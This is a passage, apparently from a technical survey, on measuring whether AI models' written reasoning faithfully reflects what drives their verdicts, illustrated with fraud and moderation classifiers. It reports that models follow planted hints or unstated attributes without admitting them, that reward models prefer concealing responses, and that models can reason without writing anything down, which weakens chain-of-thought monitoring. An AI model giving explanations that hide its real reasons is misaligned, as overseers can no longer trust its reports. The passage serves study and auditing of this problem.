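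The probe's earliest reading is taken after the guard has started writing its trace, so it can't show any verdict the guard had reached beforehand. The 0.67 figure measures confidence, not accuracy. If it is an average over many inputs, it could stay flat while confidence rises on some and falls on others. An early leaning can also weaken as the model writes, as it did for the distilled student in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*.

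*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not treat an answer that is readable early as direct evidence that the text is unfaithful. It also proves a general limit on tests of this kind. If a model that uses its reasoning and a model that ignores it respond identically to every edit the tester tries, any score calculated from those responses will be the same for both. The tester therefore needs an edit to which the two models would respond differently.

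One such edit replaces the student's reasoning with a trace that argues for the opposite verdict. For the 940-dollar order, the tester has another model argue that the purchase is legitimate because the account is three years old and customers do replace their phones and send gifts to distant relatives. The tester removes any sentence that names the verdict, substitutes the remaining text for the student's reasoning, and forces the student to give a verdict. As a control, the same model also writes a new trace arguing for fraud, which shows how much any unfamiliar text affects the student's verdict.

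| Measurement | If the verdict depends on the text | If the student settles it without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled traces | Usually the same verdict | Usually the same verdict |
| Probe, early and late | May read the same | Reads the same |
| New trace for the same verdict | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Trace for the opposite verdict | Verdict often changes | Verdict stays |

The tester should also force a verdict without a trace, which supplies the first verdict that Na's definition requires. If that verdict nearly always matches the final one, and opposing traces don't change it, that is strong evidence that the reasoning is post hoc. A student that has only answered after reasoning may behave oddly without a trace, so this test works best with a model trained to answer both with and without one, like the model in *Safety Through Reasoning*.

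Swapping can also mislead. A student may follow a planted argument that it would never have written itself. It may also take the opposing argument into account but keep its verdict because that argument is weak. Testing with both strong and weak arguments helps, because a student that uses the text should respond more to the strong ones.

Even when swapping the trace clearly changes the verdict, the test does not detect the price rule. Suppose the student has learned to write suspicious-sounding traces about orders just under 1,000 dollars, and then bases its verdict on those traces. Swapping the trace changes the verdict because the verdict depends on the text. But the price determined which text the student wrote, and that text mentions only the device and the address.

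### An audit of 500 orders

Suppose the shop runs its student model on 500 past orders twice, once letting it write out its full reasoning and once making it give a verdict without any. The verdicts differ on 30 orders.

| | Correct with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without reasoning | 440 | 12 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 18 | 30 |

The reasoning corrected 18 verdicts and made 12 wrong, so accuracy rose from 90.4 to 91.6 percent. This gain may be due to chance, because if reasoning were equally likely to correct a verdict or make it wrong, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur in about 36 percent of such audits. Both kinds of change count equally as evidence that the verdict depends on the reasoning. The net gain of six orders leaves out the 24 changes that cancel out.

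How much a change on 30 of 500 orders matters depends on how often the student flags an order. Suppose it flags 50 orders in each run. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would then differ on 90 orders on average, so 30 is well below chance. The student must also have flagged 35 orders both times, 15 only with reasoning and 15 only without. So although 94 percent of all verdicts stayed the same, 30 percent of the fraud verdicts given after reasoning appeared only when the student reasoned.

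Randomness could explain some of the 30 changes. The shop can check by running the student with reasoning a second time. If the two reasoned runs differ on 25 orders, very little of the difference can be attributed to the reasoning. If they differ on only three, the reasoning step probably changed most of the 30. The audit still wouldn't show which sentence mattered on those orders, or whether the verdicts changed because of the reasoning's content or the extra computation. Cutting the trace sentence by sentence would help answer the first question, and replacing it with filler would help answer the second.

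The audit doesn't show whether the student's verdicts on the other 470 orders were independent of its written reasoning, or whether the reasoning led to the same verdicts the student would have given without it. The shop could replace the reasoning on all 470 with traces that support the opposite verdict. If 400 verdicts changed, the text could influence the student's verdict even where its own reasoning made no visible difference. If only 20 changed, the reasoning on most of those orders would probably be post-hoc.

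### Erasing a step from the model

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the student's parameters untouched. If the shop removes "distant delivery addresses are common in fraud", the student can still apply that rule, because it learned it in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore erase the step from the model itself. Their test works as follows:

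1. Have the model answer each question directly and again after reasoning, and keep only the questions on which the two answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. Take a copy of the model and train it to make one of the sentences less probable. The training counts only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model doesn't forget how to write reasoning. It also penalises changes in how the model handles unrelated sentences.
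4. Ask the altered copy for a direct answer, with no trace.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy for every other sentence.

If y is the original answer, M the original model and Mᵢ the copy without step i, the effect of that step is

P(y | M) − P(y | Mᵢ)

Tutek and colleagues count a whole trace as faithful if at least one of its steps changes the answer when erased, so a trace passes even if its other steps have no effect.

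Erasing the sentences made them 19 to 72 percent less probable on average, depending on the model and the questions. An erasure that damaged the whole model would also change its answers, so the researchers checked for such damage. The altered copies kept at least 94 percent of their answers to other questions from the same set, and their scores on a broad exam hardly changed.

The researchers tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Erasing a reasoning step changed the answer for between 22 and 71 percent of traces. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, erasing a step changed more answers than adding a mistake to the text. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on difficult science questions, erasure changed 40 percent of answers and added mistakes changed 16 percent. Added mistakes sometimes changed more answers, as with Phi-3 on StrategyQA,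 where they changed 50 percent and erasure changed 22 percent.

Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds. When the answer doesn't change, the trace may be unfaithful, but the erasure may also have failed, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. They also asked people how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effects, so readers were poor judges of which steps mattered.

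Swapping tests whether the verdict depends on the text the student writes, while erasure tests whether the knowledge expressed in that text also produces the verdict when the student writes nothing. A student that writes its verdict before its reasoning always fails the swapping test but could pass the erasure test. Erasure could therefore help a team whose student answers directly and explains itself only on request.

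The test has drawbacks for a fraud classifier. Much of a fraud trace repeats facts from the order, such as the new device, and the student can still read those in the order however thoroughly it is retrained to erase them. Erasure makes more sense for general rules, such as the one about distant addresses. The test also excludes every case in which the direct and reasoned answers differ, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) keeps that restriction when it uses the same measure. In the audit, the restriction would remove the 30 orders on which reasoning visibly changed the outcome. The shop would also need access to the student's parameters and a separate round of training for every sentence.

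### Detectors on unfamiliar data

These tests take several runs per case, so some researchers train a detector to predict whether a trace is faithful. The detector can use the trace, the model's responses to edits, or its hidden states. Its training labels are approximate. For example, researchers can plant a decisive clue and label the trace unfaithful if it doesn't mention the clue, or they can ask experts to judge.

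Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors on 14,996 traces produced from 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faithful trace above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector's evidence | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
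| Final hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Changes in hidden states over the trace (SIFT) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The edit-based detector, which is closest to Lanham and colleagues' tests, performed best on familiar data, but its performance dropped the most when the data changed. It also reversed its verdict on 33 percent of traces after a rewording that should have made no difference. SIFT, the researchers' own detector, reversed its verdict on 8 percent, but it gave no verdict on about half of all traces.

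Some of this instability arises because training the detector gives a slightly different result each time. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the instability to this randomness, but their breakdown supports that figure for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, it was about 30 percent. Averaging several separately trained copies helps and takes little extra work, and it brought a simpler detector within 0.01 of SIFT on the paper's overall score. A shop offered a detector validated on mathematics problems should assume that it will do much worse on orders until a test on the shop's own data shows otherwise.

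### Reasoning that the model doesn't write

The results of all these tests can also change when a developer replaces the student's base model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how well models reason without writing anything down. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict ordinary text better before any fine-tuning, were better at this, and some changes in architecture also improved it. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that fine-tuned models do more unwritten reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity.

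The OpenAI study also measured how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this ability. Distilled students learn from such text, but the finding may not apply to a small classifier trained on short traces. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning, but they expect that reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

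If the shop trains a newer base model as its student on the same traces, the explanations may look the same while the verdicts depend on them less, as happened with the larger models that Lanham and colleagues tested. The shop would have to repeat the audit on the new student, because the old results came from a different model.

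## Testing whether the explanation names what drove the verdict

Editing the student's reasoning can't reveal the price rule, so a tester has to edit the order itself. The tester runs the student on the original order and on a copy with one detail changed, then checks whether the verdict changed and whether the new explanation mentions that detail. This test works on any student that explains its verdicts, including one that writes the verdict first.

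### Inserting words that change the verdict

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. The researchers searched for words that changed a model's verdict when added to a case. An explanation of the new verdict failed the test if it contained none of the added words. In one example, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and judged that neither implied nor contradicted the other. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the verdict to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, which didn't mention "blue".

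The researchers tested four versions of a small T5 model on three sets of questions. They inserted words in two ways, either adding random adjectives and adverbs or using a second model to propose insertions. In 31 to 59 percent of test cases, the two methods together found an insertion that changed the verdict but that the explanation didn't mention. The researchers tried many insertions on each case and counted the case if any of them exposed an omission, so the result doesn't mean that the same share of ordinary explanations is unfaithful. A longer search could also have raised the figure.

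### Comparing mentions with and without an effect

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass this test every time by copying the whole case into its explanation. An explanation is informative only if it names the details that mattered and leaves out those that didn't. They also objected to counting only changed verdicts, because an edit that moves the probability of fraud from 49 to 51 percent then counts as important, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not count.

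Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the size of each effect as a total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(label before the edit) − P(label after the edit)|

The sum runs over all labels. With two labels, TVD is just the change in the probability of fraud, so a fall from 99 to 60 percent gives 0.39. The score is the correlation, across many edits, between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the edit:

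CCT = [(mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / standard deviation of TVD] × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

A score of 0 means mentions carry no information about which edits mattered. Even very good explanations usually score below 1, because the effects of edits vary in size, while an explanation either mentions an edit or doesn't.

These are the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that gave its verdict before its explanation:

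| | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes that the explanation omits | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| CCT | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the explanations omitted the fewest important edits but had the lowest correlation. They repeated so much of each question that they mentioned most inserted words, important or not.

Suppose the shop changes the card's country on 200 orders. The verdict changes on 40 of them, and 14 of those 40 new explanations (35 percent) mention the country. On the other 160 orders, 48 explanations (30 percent) mention it.

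| | Country mentioned | Country not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Verdict unchanged | 48 | 112 | 160 |

An explanation's mention of the country is therefore very weak evidence that the country affected the verdict. Changing the country altered the verdict in 23 percent of cases where the explanation mentioned it (14 of 62) and in 19 percent of cases where it didn't (26 of 138).

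*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a version of the correlation that needs only these four counts:

phi = (14 × 112 − 26 × 48) / √(40 × 160 × 62 × 138) = 0.04

If the country still appeared in 35 percent of the explanations for changed verdicts but in only 5 of the 160 explanations for unchanged verdicts, phi would be 0.43. The paper finds that phi predicts most of the variation in CCT. Phi should suit a student that reasons before its verdict, since its probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 anyway.

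*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that counts a failure only when the edit changes the verdict and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. The score is the share of all cases that aren't failures, so it can be high just because few verdicts change. The shop, with 26 failures in 200 orders, would score 87 percent. If only four verdicts had changed, and none of those four explanations mentioned the edit, it would score 98 percent. The paper therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the edit when the verdict changes.

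Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ask whether tests like these measure faithfulness, since they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the computation that produced them. A student could pass even if it learned to flag foreign cards from its labels and separately learned to write about foreign cards from its traces. Siegel and colleagues accept a weaker standard, which they call explanatory faithfulness. It requires the explanation to identify what mattered, even if the verdict doesn't depend on the text. That is enough for a reviewer who wants to know which details affected a decision, but not for a developer who hopes to correct the verdict by correcting the reasoning.

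### Planted cues

A tester can also add a hint that points to a particular answer, instead of editing a detail of the case. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models like GPT-3.5 often followed the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

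In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They added seven kinds of cue to exam questions and kept the cases where the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. They then used another model to check whether the reasoning presented the cue as a reason for the answer, since merely repeating the cue didn't count. The table compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model.

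| Cue | R1 switches its answer | R1 admits the cue | V3 admits the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 18.7% | 59.4% | 6.5% |
| A long argument for the answer | 10.5% | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| A wrongly labelled example | 9.5% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| A black square beside the answer | 12.9% | 25.2% | 0.8% |
| A white square beside the answer | 8.2% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 9.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
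| The user asks, "Are you sure?" | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning models did much better than the others, but their admissions were not always true. Chua and Evans also checked how often the cue had changed the answer when the reasoning credited it. For the professor cue, the rate was 63 percent for R1 but only 24 percent for a Gemini reasoning model. In about three quarters of its admissions, the Gemini model would have given the same answer without the cue.

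They also suggest why other models rarely admit to using a cue. Developers often train these models with a reward model that scores the whole response. When GPT-4o served as the reward model and rated pairs of responses with the same answer, it usually preferred the one that concealed the cue. A grader that isn't shown that the answer has changed may mistake an honest admission for confusion. The rubric reward in Liu, Lu and colleagues' moderation research could have a similar effect.

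How often a model admits that a hint influenced its answer depends heavily on the hint's wording and on the judge. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which R1 admitted this 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. Young worded the same six types of hint more explicitly and measured 74.8 percent for R1. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had almost no relationship with model size.

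How often models acknowledged using a hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 79 percent for a leaked answer key but only 36 percent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. For the professor hint, the rate was 54 percent according to one judge and 97 percent under a second procedure that accepted certain keywords as proof. A vendor's acknowledgment rate therefore means little unless the vendor also publishes the hints and the judging rule.

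Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the general model behind gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. These counts are rough, but they suggest that a platform should test the text its readers will see. If it sends users a short summary of each trace, a good result for the trace doesn't show that the summary is faithful.

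Where the cue appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences on matters such as politics or ethics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved email thread. Some versions summarised the preference, and others contained only raw messages from which the model had to infer it. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

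All 15 models stated that decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. These were opinion questions, so the numbers may not apply to fraud. But a fraud student also reads raw records, where the shop can plant a cue. For example, the shop could add a note to an honest order saying that an analyst suspected the customer last year, then check whether the student flags the order and whether its explanation gives the note as a reason.

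### Unstated reasons in yes-or-no decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions much closer to a classifier's. Seven models decided whether to approve loans, interview job candidates or admit students. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but were missing from the models' stated reasons.

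One experiment added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debts too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. The debts were real, but they were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

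Their counting rules are useful for any classifier. An explanation that merely repeats an attribute from the application doesn't count as citing it, but one that dismisses it as "not a factor" does. To rule out chance, they use McNemar's test to compare the numbers of changes in each direction, since random variation should push about as many decisions towards approval as towards rejection. Suppose 34 of the shop's 40 changed verdicts went from legitimate to fraud when the card became foreign, and 6 went the other way. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries. With a 20 to 20 split, the changes might be noise.

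Testing many attributes increases the risk of a false discovery, so the researchers divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attributes they test. A shop testing 20 attributes would use 0.0025. Even so, a third of the effects they report have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero, so a shop should check that a small effect also appears in new orders before acting on it.

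The researchers list an attribute as unstated only if at most 30 percent of the relevant responses cite it. The shop's card country, cited in 35 percent, would be left off the list even though 26 of 40 explanations omit it. The threshold helps researchers choose what to investigate, but an attribute above it can still be missing from most of the explanations that should name it.

### Deleting the cited evidence

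Some explanations quote the words or fields that supposedly decided the verdict, and a tester can delete them. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2020. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the original verdict, and the averages run over all tested cases:

comprehensiveness = average of [p(whole case) − p(case without the cited evidence)]

sufficiency = average of [p(whole case) − p(cited evidence alone)]

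High comprehensiveness means that removing the evidence weakens the verdict. Sufficiency near zero means that the evidence alone supports the verdict about as strongly as the whole case does. Suppose the student gives the comment about the new neighbours a 97 percent probability of being harmful and cites "as we all know". Without those words, the probability is still 93 percent, so comprehensiveness is only 0.04. Replacing the group's name with "the new tenants" lowers the probability to 20 percent, so the verdict depended mostly on the name, which the explanation didn't cite.

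A tester can also delete the evidence piece by piece. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average comprehensiveness over the deletion steps:

AOPC = (1 / number of steps) × Σ comprehensiveness at each step

Islam and colleagues applied this measure to the phrases that their guard model ARBITER lists to justify an unsafe verdict. They deleted the first cited phrase, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, rerunning the model each time. Before any deletion, the average probability of "unsafe" was about 0.99. The table shows how far it fell for five of the nine combinations of training and test data.

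| Trained on | Tested on | One phrase | Two | Three | All | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 0.458 | 0.711 | 0.783 | 0.808 | 0.690 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 0.231 | 0.397 | 0.507 | 0.608 | 0.436 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.123 | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.439 | 0.296 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 0.358 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.572 | 0.485 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 0.530 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.699 |

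In the first row, the four drops average 0.690. The lowest area, 0.296, is for the model trained and tested on WildGuardMix. In that test, the average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.561 after the researchers deleted every cited phrase, so other parts of the prompt drove much of the verdict. All three models had their highest area on AEGIS2.0 and their lowest on WildGuardMix. So the score depends on the prompts as well as the model, and a vendor could improve it by choosing an easier test set.

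The results show that ARBITER's verdicts respond to the words it cites. The researchers didn't edit its hypotheses or its deliberation, so the results don't show whether the verdicts depend on those too. They also tested only prompts that the model had correctly flagged. Deleting the harmful words from a harmful request often leaves a harmless one, and any competent classifier should then change its verdict, so a large drop is partly a sign of accuracy.

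False alarms would be a harder test, because the phrases that look like good evidence are less likely to be the real cause. Islam and colleagues had suitable cases from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill" for stopping a computer process. A version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless prompts. Deleting the cited phrases from the wrongly flagged prompts would show whether the model had cited the words that misled it.

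The study also reports no control deletion. A tester should remove the same number of other content words, chosen at random, from each prompt and subtract the resulting drop in probability from the 0.808 drop. That drop would be impressive if random deletions lowered the probability by 0.10, but if they lowered it by 0.70, the cited phrases would matter little more than other words. The control also penalises a model that cites nearly the whole prompt, because few other words would remain to delete.

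A sufficiency test, which the study doesn't report, would catch a different failure, in which the reasons cited aren't enough to produce the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues built new cases from the reasons in an explanation and checked whether the model gave the same verdict. On ComVE, where the task is to spot the sentence that defies common sense, up to 40 percent of explanations failed. The shop could build an order with the two details the student cited, a new device and a distant address, and give every other field an ordinary value, including a price of 60 dollars. If the student approves the order, its explanation fails the test.

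In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) applied deletion to hate speech in English, Chinese and Korean, masking the words that each explanation quoted and measuring how much the probability of "hateful" changed. A model's accuracy predicted the score for its quotations poorly. On HateCheck, one of their six datasets, Mistral-7B classified 85 percent of texts correctly but its quotations scored 0.156, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 93 percent accurate and scored 0.751.

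For texts that a model calls harmless, Hu and Lee's score is one minus the change, so quoting irrelevant words gives a nearly perfect result. A tester should therefore report scores for harmful and harmless verdicts separately. Hu and Lee also found that their scores agreed well with three annotators' judgments of whether the quoted words influenced the prediction. But the annotators could only guess from the text, so this agreement is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

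### Choosing edits for comments and orders

For moderation, the most useful edits separate what a comment means from features that merely accompany abuse.

| Edit to the comment | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| Name a different religious group | Only if the insinuation depends on the group |
| Rewrite it in a regional dialect or informal spelling | No |
| Quote it in order to condemn it | Yes, if the policy allows such quotation |
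| Replace the sarcasm with plain thanks | Yes |

Swapping the group name in a comment can correctly change the verdict. "Such peaceful neighbours, as we all know" is an insult because it plays on a stereotype that one group is violent. With the name of a group that has no such reputation, the sentence may be harmless. The tester should also swap names in sincere comments, such as thanks for help after a flood, where the group should never affect the verdict.

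Dialect is a good test because a student's explanation is unlikely ever to cite dialect as the reason for flagging a comment. The unstated influences that Arcuschin and colleagues discovered included writing formality and English proficiency. Fluent speakers of the dialect should check the rewritten comments, since a clumsy imitation can read as mockery and become harmful itself.

Fraud data usually comes as a table, so the tester can change one field at a time. The order still has to be one that a customer could place:

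1. Choose a field and take its new value from a similar real order.
2. Update whatever follows from it. A card from another country has a different issuing bank, and any field that compares the card's country with the delivery address must change too.
3. Check that the new combination of values occurs among past orders.
4. Run both versions several times, and record the verdict, its probability and whether the explanation cites the changed field.

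Trying one new value per field isn't enough. The student with the price rule flags orders between 900 and 1,000 dollars, so changing 940 to 960 has no effect, but changing it to 640 or 1,050 may reverse the verdict. The tester should try values on both sides of any limit that fraudsters might know about.

Changing one field at a time can also miss causes when either of two fields is enough to produce the verdict. If an order has both a new device and a distant address, and either would lead to a fraud verdict, changing only one leaves the verdict the same, so both look irrelevant. Changing them together reveals their effect. Testing every pair of 20 fields takes 190 edits per order, so the shop might test only pairs of the fields that appear most often in the explanations.

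### The objection that edited cases are unnatural

An edited case may look unlike anything the student saw in training. If the verdict changes, the cause could be the unfamiliar text rather than the detail the tester meant to study. An explanation would then be right to omit that detail.

Some evidence supports this objection. Atanasova and colleagues found that, on all three of their question sets, explanations usually left out random insertions more often than insertions proposed by their second model. They suspect this was because the random words were rare in the data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) raises the same problem for LIME, a widely used method that estimates words' importance by deleting them, which leaves broken text. On hate speech, LIME scored 0.336 at identifying the important words, where 0.5 is chance. Having a language model rewrite the text produces more natural wording but can fail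 in another way. LLiMe, a method that does this, produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate-speech cases, and the paper suggests that safety filters may be one reason for its weak results.

Atanasova and colleagues reply that the explanation should still mention the inserted words, because inserting them changed the model's verdict. This is only partly convincing. If a strange adjective distracts the model from the rest of the sentence, the adjective did cause the change, but the test provides little evidence about explanations of ordinary cases.

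Screening the edits is a better solution. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate their insertions and kept the 20 percent it rated most sensible. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to reject edits that changed more than the intended attribute, though some unlikely combinations still got through.

A neutral edit can measure the remaining instability. When Chua and Evans put "Please answer this question:" in front of their questions, models changed 1 to 4 percent of their answers. The shop could change the last digit of the order number. If that alters 3 percent of verdicts and changing the card's country alters 20 percent, such instability can explain only a small part of the country's effect.

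Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in the reasoning and found them in up to 14 percent of one model's transcripts in one condition. Removing those transcripts hardly changed the gap between user messages and tool results.

A shop with millions of past orders can avoid the risk of unnatural edits by instead comparing real orders that match in every recorded field except the card's country. Exact matches are rare, so the shop has to accept near matches that also differ in small ways. If the country affects the verdict in both edited orders and matched real ones, but the explanations omit it, unnatural edits are unlikely to have caused the result.

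## Checking that policy, reasoning and verdict agree

Editing the reasoning or the case means running the student again, often several times per case. Comparing the reasoning the student has already written with the policy and the verdict takes less compute, and a shop can do it for every order in its logs.

If the reasoning concludes that the policy allows an order but the verdict is fraud, the student did not draw the verdict from its stated reasoning. Even when the reasoning and verdict agree, the student may still have reached the verdict another way. For example, its explanation of the 940-dollar order fits both the policy and the verdict, but the student based its decision on the price.

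People can make these comparisons consistently. When Islam and colleagues checked ARBITER, their two annotators gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time. ARBITER's deliberation and verdict agreed in about 85 percent of 200 cases. When the two disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. ARBITER's labels were correct more often than its deliberations, so a shop that automatically replaced each verdict with the conclusion of the reasoning could make its results worse. It should send orders to a person when the reasoning and verdict disagree.

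### Scoring the two links

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, turned this comparison into a score and then trained a guard model to raise it. They treat moderation as a chain from a written policy to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the verdict. A judge, which is another language model, scores each link:

policy grounding = J(policy, case, reasoning)

decision entailment = J(reasoning, verdict)

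consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

The policy grounding score is high when the reasoning identifies the relevant rule and connects it to the case. The judge scores decision entailment by how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, giving 10 points if it follows fully and 1 to 3 if the two contradict each other. The number λ sets the balance between the two scores.

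A weighted sum can hide a contradiction between a trace's reasoning and its verdict. With equal weights, a trace that scores 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment gets a 6, and so does a vague trace that scores 6 for both. The first trace applies the policy correctly but gives a verdict that contradicts its reasoning, which is a more serious fault in a guard model. A developer who filters traces by weighted sum should also set a minimum for each score.

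To count failures in a guard's output, Wang and colleagues use low entailment alone and distinguish two kinds:

- Under-enforcement: the reasoning recognises harm, but the verdict is "harmless". The student explains that "as we all know" is sarcastic and insinuates violence, then lets the comment through.
- Over-enforcement: the verdict is "harmful", but the reasoning doesn't support it. The student describes the comment as a sincere welcome, then flags it.

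A platform should count these separately, since the first kind lets abuse through and the second removes legitimate posts.

The judge's instructions make the entailment score harder to interpret. By definition, entailment depends only on the reasoning and the verdict, but the judge's input also includes the case. Under its prompt, the judge must deduct two points for each type of harm the reasoning missed, and further points for overlooked context, such as irony. Suppose the student's reasoning treats the comment about the neighbours as sincere praise, and its verdict is "harmless". The verdict follows from the reasoning, but a judge that detects the sarcasm will lower the score. The measure therefore mixes consistency with correctness, which may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found lower F1 among cases with lower consistency.

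### Training a guard model to be consistent

ConsisGuard's training has two parts. In the first, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, receives a case, the correct verdict and a policy covering 25 categories of risk, and writes the reasoning. The student learns to imitate only the traces whose consistency score reaches a threshold.

Both scores contribute to the filter, but grounding matters more. Removing the grounding score lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's F1 on harmful prompts from 81.58 to 79.90, while removing the entailment score lowered it to 80.88. Entailment probably matters less because a teacher that is given the verdict in advance seldom produces reasoning that contradicts it, so the entailment filter has little to remove.

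The second part works on the student's internal activations. Attention heads are components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, which measures how particular components affect the output, to find the heads most involved in writing the reasoning and those most involved in giving the verdict. They added up each group's average activations to get two vectors, v_R for reasoning and v_Y for the verdict. They computed the same vectors from highly consistent traces, marked here with an asterisk, and penalised the student for departing from them:

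L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference. The third, weighted by η, preserves the difference between the two vectors, which is meant to represent the step from reasoning to verdict. The full loss is the ordinary imitation loss plus this penalty and another that keeps the student close to its state after the first part.

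The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter student, averaged over five collections of prompts and five of replies.

| Version | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Alignment without distilled traces | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Distilled traces without alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
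| Both (ConsisGuard) | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

Most of the improvement in detection comes from the traces. Adding the alignment raised F1 by 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 on replies, and consistency by about 0.3 on both. The two middle rows have nearly the same consistency on prompts, though one version detects harm much better, so a high consistency score is weak evidence of accuracy.

Aligning randomly chosen heads or the model's last layer helped less, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. But the vectors are averages, and a student can match an average while still deciding individual cases without using its reasoning. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that edits the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes accordingly, so their results don't show that the alignment made the verdict depend on the reasoning.

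Their comparison of ConsisGuard with direct preference optimisation, the method GuardReasoner uses to learn from pairs of outputs, shows that a model can score higher on consistency but detect harm less well. On prompts in this comparison, preference training reached a consistency of 9.65, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 for detecting harm was slightly lower, at 80.69 against 81.58. The pattern was the same for replies.

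Wang and colleagues call the consistency gained from preference training surface-level because that training did less to align the internal vectors. But ConsisGuard trains directly on those vectors, so its better alignment is to be expected. If a judge can give surface-level consistency a 9.65, ConsisGuard's 9.36 could be for surface-level consistency too.

The difference may also be noise. The paper gives the model before training a consistency score of 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another. That gap is larger than the difference between the two methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases and that wider human checks would help.

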